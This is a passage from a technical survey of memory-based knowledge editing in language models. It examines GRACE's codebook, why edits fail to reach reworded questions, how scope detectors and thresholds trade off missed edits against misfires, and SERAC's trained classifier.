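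The datasets also differ in how many edits GRACE can merge. Rizwan and colleagues point out that many ZsRE edits share an answer, which lets GRACE merge them. CounterFact has many prompts with nearly the same wording but different answers, such as those about the twin cities of Cologne and London, which lead to splits. The gap between 137 and 658 entries on ZsRE probably arises because two hundred questions in five wordings have far fewer distinct answers than a thousand separate facts would. The radius matters too, since a smaller one leaves fewer prompts close enough to merge.

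### Running costs

Every query now requires searching the keys. Hartvigsen and colleagues found that T5 ran 1.32 times slower than the unedited model on average while its codebook grew to about 4,500 entries. The slowdown stayed the same as entries accumulated because the hardware could compare a query with all the keys in one operation.

The reported slowdown is greater on larger models. Fang and colleagues measured 100 milliseconds per query for both GRACE and HoReN with 1,000 edits in LLaMA-3.1-8B, compared with 30 for AlphaEdit, which adds no computation at inference time. On SEA-LION, GRACE and HoReN took 330 milliseconds and AlphaEdit took 90. The search can hardly explain the difference, because comparing one query with 1,000 keys of 14,336 numbers takes about 14 million multiplications, while an 8-billion-parameter model needs roughly 8 billion to process a single token. Most of the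 delay probably comes from how the code handles the lookup, and better engineering might remove it.

Lookup time can also grow with the codebook. Rizwan and colleagues found that MELO's rose from 0.3 milliseconds with 269 entries to 2.1 milliseconds with 1,554. The delay is still small, but it grew slightly faster than the number of entries.

Making an edit is fairly quick. GRACE took 0.13 seconds per edit on GPT2-XL, compared with 0.26 for fine-tuning and 0.64 for ROME. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, GRACE took 1.7 seconds and AlphaEdit took 4.0.

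Memory grows with the number of entries. T5's 137 entries needed 210,569 stored numbers, or 0.35% of the model's size. HoReN adds about 4.08 million numbers per 1,000 edits on LLaMA-3.1-8B, while WISE adds a fixed 58.7 million from the start. Fang and colleagues therefore estimate that HoReN becomes larger than WISE at 14,000 to 15,000 edits. As with GRACE, their figure leaves out the keys. Counting them lowers the crossover to about 7,000 edits, or to about 3,200 if each key is as long as the input to *W*₂. Even then, the codebook would use less than 1% as much memory as the model.

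One proposal for slowing this growth is to compress the keys or merge related edits, but merging makes individual edits harder to remove.

### Inspecting and undoing edits

Removing an edit from a weight matrix is a research problem. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) tries to remove all edits at once by discarding the strongest components of the edited matrices. It reports that this reversed 47% to 67% of 1,000 MEMIT edits, depending on the model, and 63% to 81% of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits.

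Removing only some of the edits is harder still. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) train gates that weaken the parts of the matrix most closely tied to the unwanted edits. When they did this to ROME edits in GPT2-XL, the model kept its edited output for 74% of the edits that were supposed to stay. Both methods assume the original weights are no longer available. An operator who has kept those weights and a list of the edits can start again, but has to redo every edit except the unwanted ones.

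With a codebook, the operator can undo an edit by deleting its entry. Hartvigsen and colleagues noted this advantage in the original GRACE paper, and Luo and colleagues later tested it in SoLA, an editor that stores a small trained module for each edit. Deleting one key restored the model's original answer and left the other edits working. Luo and colleagues call SoLA the first reversible editing method, but GRACE's edits were already reversible.

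The codebook can also be inspected. Hartvigsen and colleagues detached it and recorded which held-out questions fell within each key's radius. Some keys captured a steady number of questions throughout editing, while for others the number varied widely. An operator could use the same check to find entries that capture too much. Inspecting the codebook would also help after tampering, because a malicious edit has to appear there as an entry, while a malicious change to a weight matrix is much harder to find. However, the keys are vectors, and GRACE stores the text of the target but not of the prompt, so a useful record needs the prompts as well.

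It is easiest to delete one edit without removing others when every edit has its own entry, as in the editor that Rizwan and colleagues propose. In GRACE, deleting one of T5's 137 entries would have removed about seven edits on average.

Splits also make edits harder to undo. In the example on the line, deleting C leaves A with a radius of 0.5, although it was 2 before C was added. Restoring the old radius brings back A's lost rephrasings, but C's prompt, which lies 1 away from A, then gets A's answer again, and that may have been the mistake C was meant to correct. To return the codebook to an earlier state, an operator needs a log of every radius change as well as a list of the edits.

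## Why rephrased questions miss the stored edit

GRACE keeps its edits almost perfectly, but on most models it applies them to few prompts beyond the exact ones it has stored. The table gives some of its published generalisation scores.

| Source | Model | Questions | Edits | Generalisation | Locality |
|:---|:---|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B | ZsRE | 1 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| | | | 10 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
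| | | | 100 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| | | | 1,000 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| | | | 3,000 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Fang and colleagues | LLaMA-3.1-8B | ZsRE | 1,000 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | ZsRE | 1,000 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Rizwan and colleagues | GPT2-XL | ZsRE | 1,000 | 0.010 | 1.000 |
| | GPT2-XL | CounterFact | 2,000 | 0.003 | 0.996 |
| | T5-small | ZsRE | 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.730 |
| | T5-small | CounterFact | 2,000 | 0.140 | 0.860 |

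Fang and colleagues tested seven models on ZsRE. GRACE scored between 0.01 and 0.06 on all of them, and its scores barely changed between 100 and 10,000 edits.

The exception is T5 on ZsRE, which is also the source of the claim that GRACE generalises. Hartvigsen et al. split each question's wordings into edits and held-out rephrasings. As they made 3,000 edits to T5, the score on the held-out rephrasings rose steadily. By the end, a held-out rephrasing could match any of several stored wordings of the same question. Wang et al. and Fang et al. stored only one wording per edit, which is a harder test.

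The 0.993 may be a misprint. Rizwan and colleagues write that the weight editor MEMIT has high locality and low success on rephrasings in Llama-2-7b, but their table shows the opposite, so they may have swapped the two columns in some rows. If the T5 row for GRACE has the same error, GRACE's generalisation score on ZsRE is 0.730, still far above its score on any decoder-only model.

### What a low score can mean

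A rephrased question can trigger its own edit, trigger a different edit, or trigger nothing, in which case the unedited model answers. The generalisation score *G* combines these cases:

$$G = p_{\text{own}}\,s_{\text{own}} + p_{\text{other}}\,s_{\text{other}} + p_{\text{none}}\,b$$

Each *p* is the share of rephrasings that fall into that case, each *s* is the average score in that case, and *b* is the unedited model's score. A missed edit occurs when no stored edit applies to a question within scope. Missed edits score *b* on average, which can be well above zero.

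The one-edit case is the easiest to interpret. There is no other key to trigger, and no split has reduced the radius. GRACE's generalisation on LLaMA-2-7B was 0.36, and the unedited model's accuracy on the edit questions was also 0.36. On Mistral-7B the two figures were 0.36 and 0.39. If GRACE had recognised even a third of the rephrasings and answered them correctly, its score on LLaMA-2-7B would have been about 0.57. The simplest explanation is that nearly every rephrasing missed. (The 0.36 for the unedited model is for the edit prompts, but its score on the rephrasings should be similar.)

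An unedited model can score 0.36 on these questions without answering 36% of them correctly. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual evaluation in this field, including that of Wang and colleagues, as teacher forcing combined with a count of matching tokens. Under teacher forcing, the evaluator gives the model the question and the correct answer together and reads its prediction for every answer token in one pass (*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, 2026). A model that would have answered "Antarctica" to the Berkner Island question gets the first token of "South America" wrong. But because "South" is already in its input, it easily predicts "America" and scores one half.

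Yang and colleagues also scored single GRACE edits under more realistic conditions. They put instructions before the question, let the model generate freely until it reached a natural stopping point, and had another language model judge the answer. These are the results for Llama-2-7b-chat:

| Questions | Reliability, teacher forcing | Reliability, realistic test | Generalisation, teacher forcing | Generalisation, realistic test |
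|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ZsRE | 0.986 | 0.033 | 0.319 | 0.029 |
| CounterFact | 0.998 | 0.013 | 0.114 | 0.008 |
| QAEdit | 0.983 | 0.012 | 0.383 | 0.087 |

The study used its own dataset, QAEdit, and included only questions that the unedited model had answered wrongly. GRACE still scored 0.383 on the rephrasings under teacher forcing, but most of that score is probably partial credit for wrong answers.

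The later scores in the LLaMA-2-7B series are harder to explain. GRACE never changes the weights, so if every rephrasing missed the stored edits, *G* would stay at 0.36 however many edits GRACE made. But after 1,000 edits, *G* was 0.08. Even if every rephrasing that triggered an edit scored zero, at least 78% of rephrasings (1 − 0.08/0.36) would have to trigger one. The same calculation gives a minimum of 56% after ten edits.

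Wang and colleagues observed that rephrasings tend to fall outside the nearest key's radius. It seems unlikely that so many rephrasings triggered the wrong edit, because there are only nine wrong edits. It is also unlikely that the rephrasings triggered their own edits and the replacement vectors then failed. Rephrasings should trigger their own edits most often after a single edit, when the radius is at its full size, yet the score was highest then.

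A difference in scoring could account for at least part of the drop. The series starts close to the teacher-forced score Yang and colleagues measured for single ZsRE edits (0.319) and ends close to their realistic one (0.029). The formula Wang and colleagues print requires the whole edit target, which doesn't match the token count Yang and colleagues attribute to them. But a switch of metric would produce one sudden drop, and the series includes intermediate scores of 0.16, 0.15 and 0.08. Logging which key, if any, each rephrasing triggered would settle the question.

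Fang and colleagues let the model generate freely and then counted matching tokens. Their scores are easier to interpret because an unedited model gets much less credit for a wrong answer. We would expect scores of 0.01 to 0.06 if almost every lookup failed.

### Shrinking radii

Wang and colleagues attribute these misses to the splitting rule, which shrinks the radii of neighbouring keys with different answers. They made 15 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-2-7B and recorded the distance from each rephrasing and each unrelated question to its nearest key, along with that key's radius. Generalisation was low and locality was high at all four initial radii they tested (1, 3, 10 and 500).

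A radius of 500 did no better than a radius of 1. Raising the initial radius helps only up to half the distance between conflicting keys. Suppose the first two keys are 20 apart and have different answers. With an initial radius of 500, their regions overlap, and the split reduces both radii to 10. An initial radius of 50 gives the same result. With an initial radius of 3, the regions don't overlap, so both keys keep that radius.

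For a rephrasing to trigger its edit after a split, its distance *p* from its own key must satisfy

$$p < d/2,$$

where *d* is the distance between the two keys. The failure at a radius of 500 suggests that rephrasings usually lie more than half as far from their key as a question about something else does. If so, the splits expose a problem in the hidden states, and removing the splitting rule would mostly replace missed edits with misfires.

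Wang and colleagues say the radii shrink exponentially. The rule alone doesn't cause this, because it sets the new radius to half the distance between two keys, regardless of the old radius. For a radius to halve repeatedly, each new conflicting prompt would have to be half as far away as the last.

Splitting also can't explain why GRACE seems to have missed nearly every rephrasing after just one edit. The initial radius was probably too small, since Hartvigsen and colleagues had chosen 0.5 and 1.0 for much smaller models. GRACE's keys have 1,024 numbers in T5 and 14,336 in LLaMA-3-8B when they come from the input to *W*₂. If the individual numbers in two keys typically differ by the same amount in both models, distances in LLaMA-3-8B are √14 (about 3.7) times as large, so the same radius covers much less variation in wording.

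So rephrased questions miss stored edits from the start at the default radius, and raising the radius only delays the misses until conflicting edits arrive.

### The last token

Wang and colleagues suspect that GRACE also misses rephrased questions because of where its keys come from. In a decoder-only model, GRACE uses the vector at the last prompt token as the key, and they argue that this vector represents the meaning of a question poorly. A plausible reason is that training optimizes this vector only for predicting what comes next. Replies to two questions with the same meaning can naturally begin differently, so the questions' vectors may be far apart in a late layer.

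The contrast between T5 and GPT2-XL on ZsRE fits this account, but the two models differ in more than their architecture. The T5 model in the original GRACE experiments had been trained to answer questions, which may have taught its encoder to ignore differences in phrasing. T5's generalisation on CounterFact was also only 0.140, so having an encoder is not enough to make edits carry over to rephrasings. Rizwan and colleagues also tested Llama-2-7b on ZsRE, but GRACE succeeded on only 10% of the edit prompts, so that run is weak evidence about rephrasings.

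The last token's hidden state depends on everything before it, so it can change even when the question stays the same. Yang and colleagues added context, such as task instructions, before each edit question without changing the question itself. Under teacher forcing on Llama-3-8b, GRACE's reliability fell from 0.998 to 0.412, while ROME's fell only from 0.985 to 0.930. GRACE's score of 0.412 is close to the 0.366 it got on rephrased QAEdit questions in the same model, which suggests that most of the lookups failed. This matters in practice because deployed models usually receive a question after a system prompt and often after earlier conversation.

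Averaging over more tokens barely helped GRACE. When Fang and colleagues made its keys and queries from the average of the last 60% of prompt tokens, generalisation on LLaMA-3.1-8B after 1,000 edits was 0.07, compared with 0.05 in their standard test. This suggests that the last token isn't the main problem, though a better choice of tokens may still be necessary. Wang and colleagues themselves cite earlier work that found averaged token vectors to be a poor measure of similarity in decoder-only models and recommended comparing likely continuations instead.

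Still, single-token vectors can be useful for retrieval. They improved predictions in the system that Khandelwal and colleagues built on a decoder-only model, which had no fixed cutoff.

### Shared words

A near miss is a query that is worded much like an edit prompt but whose answer should not change. CounterFact has many of them. For example, the edit prompt "Thomas Arne died in the city of" has the rephrasing "Thomas Arne lost their life at" and the near miss "Bill Brandt died in the city of". If hidden states mainly reflect the words in a prompt, the near miss can lie closer to the edit's key than the rephrasing does. Rizwan and colleagues call this lexical bias.

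One test compared the vectors that an edit prompt, a rephrasing and a near miss produced at the output of a feed-forward block in each model. In the second layer, on 500 CounterFact examples, the near miss was closer to the edit prompt than the rephrasing was in 46% of cases for T5-small, 11% for Llama-2-7b and 10% for GPT2-XL.

These percentages don't explain the failure on ZsRE, because they rank the models in the wrong order. T5's result is close to chance, yet T5 is the only model on which GRACE generalised well. This is probably because ZsRE has almost no locality questions that resemble the edit prompt. Rizwan and colleagues measured word overlap with the edit prompt on a scale from 0 to 1. In ZsRE, rephrasings scored 0.32 and locality questions only 0.08, so even a crude comparison of words would separate them. In CounterFact, the scores were 0.31 and 0.29.

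Lexical bias explains T5's drop from one dataset to the other. On CounterFact, GRACE gave the edited answer for 14% of rephrasings in T5, and its locality of 0.860 means it also changed the answers to 14% of near misses. The lookup apparently couldn't distinguish rephrasings from near misses. (The paper's text gives a locality of 0.92, which would mean 8% of near misses, still a small gap.) A larger radius would have caught more rephrasings, but probably about as many additional near misses.

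For Llama-2-7b and GPT2-XL, the test probably understates the difficulty for GRACE. A case passes the test if the rephrasing is closer to the edited prompt than the near miss is (*p* < *d*). But if the near miss is itself the prompt of another edit with a different answer, GRACE splits the space between the two prompts and needs *p* < *d*/2. For example, if the near miss is at a distance of 1.0 and the rephrasing at 0.7, the case passes the test, but GRACE misses the rephrasing because the split leaves a radius of 0.5.

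Lexical bias also depends on the layer. Rizwan and colleagues chose the second layer because the bias was low there. It rose again in the middle layers and fell only slightly towards the end. They suggest that attention gradually mixes information from different tokens, which makes the parts of the vector specific to the subject's name harder to separate from the rest. Wang and colleagues placed GRACE's codebook at layer 27 of LLaMA-2-7B, and Fang and colleagues at layer 29 of LLaMA-3.1-8B, both well above the layers with the least bias.

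For models without a dedicated sentence token, Rizwan and colleagues averaged the vectors of all tokens in the triplet test, while GRACE uses only the last token's vector. Averaging includes the vectors for the subject's name directly, whereas the last token's vector contains only what attention has carried forward from the name. GRACE's keys could therefore have more or less lexical bias than these figures suggest.

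### Vector length

Fang and colleagues offer another explanation. They argue that the direction of an activation vector identifies the fact, while its length varies with wording, prompt length and the normalisation in earlier layers. Straight-line distance combines the two. For a query *q* and a key *k* separated by an angle *θ*,

$$\lVert q-k\rVert^2 = (\lVert q\rVert-\lVert k\rVert)^2 + 2\,\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta).$$

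The first term depends only on the difference in length. Suppose the key has length 10 and the radius is 1. A query of length 11.5 that points in the same direction is 1.5 away, so it doesn't trigger GRACE's edit. A query of length 10 that points 5 degrees away is at a distance of 0.87, so it does. If length is irrelevant to meaning, the first query is the better match, even though it falls outside the radius.

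The formula also shows why a fixed radius allows a smaller angle in models with longer vectors. When both vectors have length 10, a radius of 1 allows an angle of up to about 6 degrees. At length 100, it allows up to about 0.6 degrees.

To test their explanation, Fang and colleagues scaled all keys and queries to length 1, which raised GRACE's generalisation from 0.07 to 0.33 after 1,000 edits on LLaMA-3.1-8B, with no loss of locality. This is the best evidence that length matters. But the change also replaced the radius with a limit on the angle. The threshold they use for this model, a cosine of 0.85, allows an angle of 32 degrees, while a radius of 1 allows an angle that wide only if the vectors are shorter than about 1.8. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a looser cutoff, which the scaling made possible without harming locality.

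Even with vector length removed, the score was only about a third of the maximum. Rephrasings evidently differ from their edit prompts in direction as well, and lexical bias and the choice of token could matter most in this remaining gap. Fang and colleagues closed most of the gap by also moving each query slightly towards nearby keys before the comparison.

### Finding the edit and producing the answer

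Even a perfect lookup would help only if the replacement vector still produced the edit target in the new context. GRACE trains the vector on one prompt, which doesn't ensure that it will work after different words. Wang and colleagues consider this a basic weakness. They argue that a retrieved vector hardly makes the model understand an edit, and that the codebook merely memorises queries. They also say that training one vector is unlike the model's pretraining, and that a single vector gives gradient descent little room to find a solution that generalises.

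Fang and colleagues disagree and attribute the failure to routing, the step that matches a query to an entry. Results from their own editor, HoReN, support this view. HoReN also stores one vector per edit and trains it on one prompt, yet its generalisation was 0.93 after 1,000 edits on LLaMA-3.1-8B. Since missed edits score close to zero in their tests, the stored vectors must have worked for roughly 93% or more of the rephrasings that triggered them. Replacing the vectors with small trained modules with eight times as many parameters left the score at 0.93.

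This shows that a single vector can still produce a short answer when the question is reworded, but it doesn't quite show that GRACE's vectors can. HoReN adds its vector to the layer's output and trains it with a learning rate of 0.1, whereas GRACE replaces the output and uses a rate of 1.0. A direct test would give GRACE the correct entry for every rephrasing and measure how often the model outputs the edit target. Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test on a version of their own editor, which reached a generalisation of 0.72 after 2,000 edits when it always received the correct stored weights, but they didn't report one for GRACE.

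In one experiment, finding the stored edit should be easy, but producing the right answer is hard. Each edit taught GPT-J a GPT-4-written paragraph about a subject that had emerged after the model's training data ended. The test used the same opening text but measured whether the model now gave high probability to the real Wikipedia continuation. Because the prompt was identical to the one GRACE had stored, a poor result would point to the replacement vector rather than the lookup. After 75 edits, GRACE passed on 28% of the continuations, compared with 21% for the unedited model and 37% for WISE. GRACE's reliability on the paragraphs it had trained on was 0.97.

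This gives some support to the claim about understanding, because GRACE's vectors reproduced the training text far better than they transferred to other text about the same subject. But GRACE and WISE differ by only about seven edits out of 75, and MEMIT, which changes the weights, scored 27%, no better than GRACE.

In realistic tests by Yang and colleagues, GRACE's reliability on ZsRE fell from 0.986 to 0.033, which they attribute mainly to wrong text that the model generated after the correct answer. GRACE's loss covers only the tokens of the edit target, so training doesn't directly constrain what follows. ROME kept a reliability of 0.741 in the same test, which suggests that GRACE's vectors disrupt later text more than a small weight change does. Failed lookups probably contributed too, because the realistic test puts instructions before each question, and adding context alone had reduced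 GRACE's reliability to 0.412 on Llama-3-8b.

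## What a scope detector must get right

A scope detector is the part of an editor that decides whether any stored edit applies to a query and, if so, which one. GRACE makes both decisions with one rule, applying the nearest key's edit only if the query falls within that key's radius.

A scope detector can fail on a rephrased question by matching it to no edit or to the wrong one. *ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026) calls finding the right edit the address problem and distinguishes it from the write problem, which is producing the new answer once the editor has found that edit.

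### How far an edit reaches

Most tests treat only rephrasings as in scope, but a new fact can change the answers to many other questions. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) defines an edit's ripple effect as the set of facts that a model must add, change or delete to stay consistent with the edit. An edit's severity is the number of those facts. Moving Rome from Italy to France would be a severe edit because it also changes the country the Colosseum is in and the language people speak in Rome.

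Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six kinds of test question. In their running example, the edit makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of the musician Prince.

| Kind of question | Example | Answer after the edit |
|:---|:---|:---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe |
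| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Preservation | Which other sibling does Prince have? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before |

A GRACE entry can help with only some of these questions, because its replacement vector produces one answer, the edit target. That answer is right for the aliasing and Compositionality II questions, but if the entry were applied to the question about the sibling's profession, the model would wrongly answer "Nicholas Carminowe". So a detector for this kind of editor should accept only queries whose right answer is the edit target, even though the edit should change other answers too.

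Hartvigsen and colleagues concede that an edit doesn't update related facts. If an edit changes the latest pandemic in the US from swine flu to COVID, the model's answer about the second-to-last pandemic stays the same. A larger radius wouldn't help, because the stored vector would produce COVID when the right answer is now swine flu.

Reversed questions have the same problem. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) uses the false edit "Paris is the capital of England", after which the model should answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of England. On LLaMA-3-8B, AlphaEdit recalled 98.45% of edits in the original direction and 0.88% in reverse. An editor that puts the new fact in the prompt recalled 51.78% in reverse.

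Putting the edit in the prompt also works better on RippleEdits. Cohen and colleagues began the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact, which beat ROME by 29 points on average on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) compared several editors with retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up relevant text and adds it to the prompt. Retrieval did best on both models, though it scored only 0.40 on GPT-J and 0.44 on Qwen2.5-7B. A model with the new fact in its prompt can work out a different answer for each question, so an editor that stores text can use a much broader scope than one that stores vectors.

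Weight editors can change related answers without a detector, but unreliably. *SUIT* (2025) reports that single edits with AlphaEdit produced correct answers to 21% of logical generalisation questions, 48% of Compositionality I questions and none of the Compositionality II questions. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested five weight editors on GPT-J. On average, the editors updated 63% of the related facts that should change and disturbed 65% of those that should not. Facts were disturbed more often when their activation vectors lay closer to the edited fact's.

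Questions that combine facts show why a detector must also be able to reject a query. Singh broke such questions into steps and checked each step against the stored edits. Most chains of two or three facts contained only one edited fact, so most steps had no matching edit. The first version of the method stopped whenever a step matched nothing, and it answered 5% of questions correctly. Letting the unedited model answer those steps raised accuracy to 47.5%, compared with 22.5% for answering the whole question at once.

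It isn't always clear where an edit's scope ends. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) counts a query as in scope if it pertains to any edited fact, but doesn't specify how close the connection must be. RippleEdits is inconsistent. In the running example, Prince's mother stays the same, but one of the rules for generating test questions assumes that siblings share a mother, which would give Prince the same mother as Carminowe. Either reading is defensible, since half-siblings can have different mothers. An operator therefore has to choose a scope before anyone can measure how well a detector recognises it.

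### Why one threshold fails

Even if the scope is narrow and covers just rephrasings and aliases, a single distance threshold works only if every rephrasing is closer to its key than any near miss is. The invented distances below show what happens otherwise. Each query is compared only with the key of the edit it resembles, and the edit applies if the distance is below the threshold.

| Edit | Rephrasings | Near misses | Errors at 0.55 | Errors at 0.85 | Errors at 1.10 |
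|:---|:---|:---|:---|:---|:---|
| A | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.9 | none | 1 misfire | 2 misfires |
| B | 0.8, 1.0 | 1.2, 1.5 | 2 missed | 1 missed | none |
| C | 0.4, 1.0 | 0.6, 1.3 | 1 missed | 1 missed, 1 misfire | 1 misfire |
| Total | | | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Every threshold in the table gives at least three errors. A separate threshold for each edit would remove most of them. A threshold of 0.6 gives no errors for edit A, and 1.1 gives none for edit B. Edit C would still have at least one error because one of its near misses lies between its two rephrasings, and only a different way of representing the questions could fix that.

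The distances from edits to rephrasings and to near misses overlap in real data too. Rizwan and colleagues measured them on CounterFact, apparently after training a network to move rephrasings closer to their edits and near misses further away.

| Model | Rephrasings, average | Rephrasings, range | Near misses, average | Near misses, range |
|:---|---:|:---|---:|:---|
| Llama-2-7b | 0.254 | 0.02–1.59 | 1.379 | 0.616–1.853 |
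| GPT2-XL | 0.349 | 0.01–1.395 | 1.092 | 0.368–1.728 |
| T5-small | 0.491 | 0.002–1.381 | 0.534 | 0.010–1.386 |

For GPT2-XL, a threshold just above 1.395 would include every rephrasing, but also near misses at their average distance. A threshold of 0.368 would exclude every near miss, but it is barely above the average distance for rephrasings, so it would probably exclude many of them too. For Llama-2-7b, the two groups are much better separated on average, and a moderate threshold would make few errors. For T5-small, they are almost indistinguishable by distance alone.

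### GRACE's radius and layer sweep

Hartvigsen and colleagues tested how the initial radius and the choice of layer affect this trade-off by making 3,000 edits to T5 and scoring held-out rephrasings. They used 1,000 ZsRE questions with ten wordings each, placed the codebook in encoder block 0, 2, 4 or 6, and tracked the model's score on its original test questions.

With a radius of 0.1, T5 kept its original performance best, but most edits needed a new key and the model answered fewer held-out rephrasings correctly. With a radius of 3.0, edits generalised better and needed fewer keys. In a related test on up to 1,000 edits, with larger radii the model lost more edits and did worse on the original questions. Increasing the radius beyond 6.0 made no further difference.

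The choice of layer also mattered. Blocks 2 and 4, which generalised best, also preserved the original performance and kept earlier edits at radii of both 0.1 and 3.0. Block 6 did not generalise at these radii and also lost earlier edits. Increasing the radius is evidently a poor way to compensate for a layer that places different wordings of a question far apart.

A small radius can cover many rephrasings if the codebook stores enough wordings. In a separate run of 1,000 inputs at block 4, 60% of held-out rephrasings eventually fell within the 0.1 radius of a key, but the codebook grew to 547 keys. Rephrasings that matched a key usually got the right answer.

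These results probably make large radii look safer than they are. The original test questions seldom resembled the edits, so the sweep provides little evidence about near misses.

### How small error rates add up

A misfire rate that looks negligible for one key can be serious for a large codebook. As an illustration, suppose each key misfires independently on one unrelated query in 100,000. With *N* keys, the share of unrelated queries that trigger at least one edit is

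$$1-(1-10^{-5})^N.$$

If each key misfires independently on one unrelated query in 100,000, the chance that at least one key misfires on a given unrelated query is about 9.5% with 10,000 keys and 39% with 50,000. To keep that chance below 1% with 50,000 keys, each key could misfire on only about one unrelated query in five million.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how often an existing editor's keys misfire. HoReN had a locality of 0.89 after 50,000 ZsRE edits. If every edit had its own key and every misfire changed the answer, each key misfired on about one query in 430,000.

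Edits about similar subjects have similar keys, so their misfires tend to fall on the same queries. This affects a smaller share of queries than independent misfires would, but it concentrates the damage on topics with many edits, which may well be the topics users ask about most. The misfire rate also depends on how the model represents queries. *Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves an upper bound on misfires that falls exponentially as the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states increases, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary.

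The second calculation concerns how rarely users ask about edited facts. Suppose, again as an illustration, that one query in 1,000 is in scope, and that a detector recognises 90% of these but misfires on 1% of the rest. Out of a million queries:

- 1,000 are in scope, and the detector correctly applies an edit to 900 of them.
- 999,000 are out of scope, and the detector wrongly applies an edit to 9,990 of them.

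Only 900 of the detector's 10,890 firings are correct, or about 8%. Its locality would still be at least 0.99, which looks excellent in a table of results. For 90% of its firings to be correct, it could misfire on only about one in 10,000 out-of-scope queries.

Standard tests can't show this because they usually have about as many in-scope queries as out-of-scope ones. The misfire rate also depends on which out-of-scope queries people ask. Testing on near misses would give a rate that is too high for ordinary traffic. If a product's users keep asking about the same few subjects, the rate measured on ZsRE's locality questions could be too low.

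### Requirements for a better detector

The detector needs a representation that depends more on meaning than on wording, and it has to identify both the subject and the relation. Li and colleagues found that when keys left out the subject, 632 CounterFact edits had only 179 distinct keys. Recognising the subject alone is not enough, because several edits may concern different facts about the same subject. Among such edits, they identified the right one in 31% of cases using raw hidden states and in 86% using a trained representation.

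A representation built to match paraphrases does not automatically meet this requirement. Singh's own editor, INLAY, compares questions using a separate model trained for that purpose, but it tended to apply edits to questions about other facts on the same subject. An extra check on the relation reduced its rate of false activations from 97% to 67% in one test, which is still far too high.

Thresholds should also vary by edit, or at least by region of the representation space, because the distance that separates rephrasings from near misses varies. On Llama-2-7b, Rizwan and colleagues found that new rephrasings were slightly further from their edits than the training ones (0.254 against 0.240), while new near misses were slightly closer (1.379 against 1.436). A threshold that only just fits the training examples will therefore tend to make more errors on new inputs.

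Fitting a threshold requires examples of both rephrasings and near misses, because a threshold fitted only to rephrasings would accept everything and one fitted only to near misses would reject everything. GRACE receives neither, so an operator would have to write or generate the examples, or reuse a threshold that worked for similar edits.

The same applies to evaluation. Singh tried every available action, including using the unedited model, on each of 1,689 queries from three datasets. Choosing the best action for each query scored 78.74%, the same as always using the edit. Using the unedited model was never the only right choice. When Singh removed the relevant edit for half the queries, it became the only right choice for 52 of them.

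The questions in this experiment all ask about edited facts, so they cannot measure whether a detector rejects queries correctly. But CounterFact and ZsRE also include locality questions, which a detector should reject, so Singh's conclusion that current benchmarks cannot measure this is too broad.

Error rates also must not rise as edits accumulate, and a stricter threshold may not prevent this. In one of Singh's tests, raising the required confidence from 0.85 to 0.97 changed no decisions, because the wrong matches already scored above 0.97. Checking the gap between the best match and the runner-up was more useful. With 400 edits in GPT2-XL, requiring a gap of 0.15 raised locality from 0.57 to 1.00. But if a codebook stores several wordings of one edit, they can all match a query equally well, so the runner-up should be an entry with a different target.

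Finally, the detector has to work when edits arrive as well as when users ask questions, and the editor needs a rule for conflicting edits. If a new edit has a different target from a nearby one, the two prompts may be near misses, and the editor should keep both edits. If the prompts express the same question, the newer answer should usually replace the older one, as when a country gets a new prime minister. But some relations allow several answers. Cohen and colleagues distinguish changing a fact from adding one, and an edit that gives Prince a new sibling should keep Tyka Nelson as a sibling too. The editor cannot distinguish these cases by the distance between keys, so it also needs to identify the relation and whether it allows more than one answer.

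## Training a scope detector on paraphrases and near misses

GRACE compares hidden states that were not trained to indicate whether a query falls within an edit's scope. A detector can instead learn this from examples of queries that do and queries that only appear to.

### SERAC and its text classifier

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) takes this route with an editor called SERAC, which stores each edit as text. For each stored edit, a classifier estimates the probability that an incoming query falls within its scope. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a second, usually smaller language model receives the query and the corresponding edit and generates the answer. Otherwise the original model answers.

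The classifier learns from an edit *e*, a query *x*ᵢₙ within its scope and a query *x*ₒᵤₜ outside it. Training minimises

$$-\log g(e,x_{\text{in}})-\log\bigl(1-g(e,x_{\text{out}})\bigr),$$

where *g* is the predicted probability. The first term is large when the classifier rejects a query it should accept, and the second when it accepts one it should reject. To find hard out-of-scope queries, Mitchell and colleagues searched existing questions for ones that a sentence-similarity model rated close to the edit.

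They tried two kinds of classifier. The one that needs less compute turns the edit and the query into separate vectors and takes exp(−*d*²) as the probability, where *d* is the distance between them. A probability of 0.5 then corresponds to a distance of √(ln 2), or about 0.83, so this version works much like GRACE with one fixed radius, except that training has shaped the vector space. The other classifier reads both texts together, which helps when a single detail matters. For example, two reports of US coronavirus deaths, one giving 105,000 and the other 111,000, are hard to tell apart once each is reduced to a single vector. On a fact-checking task, edits changed 25% of out-of-scope answers with the first classifier and 7% with the second.

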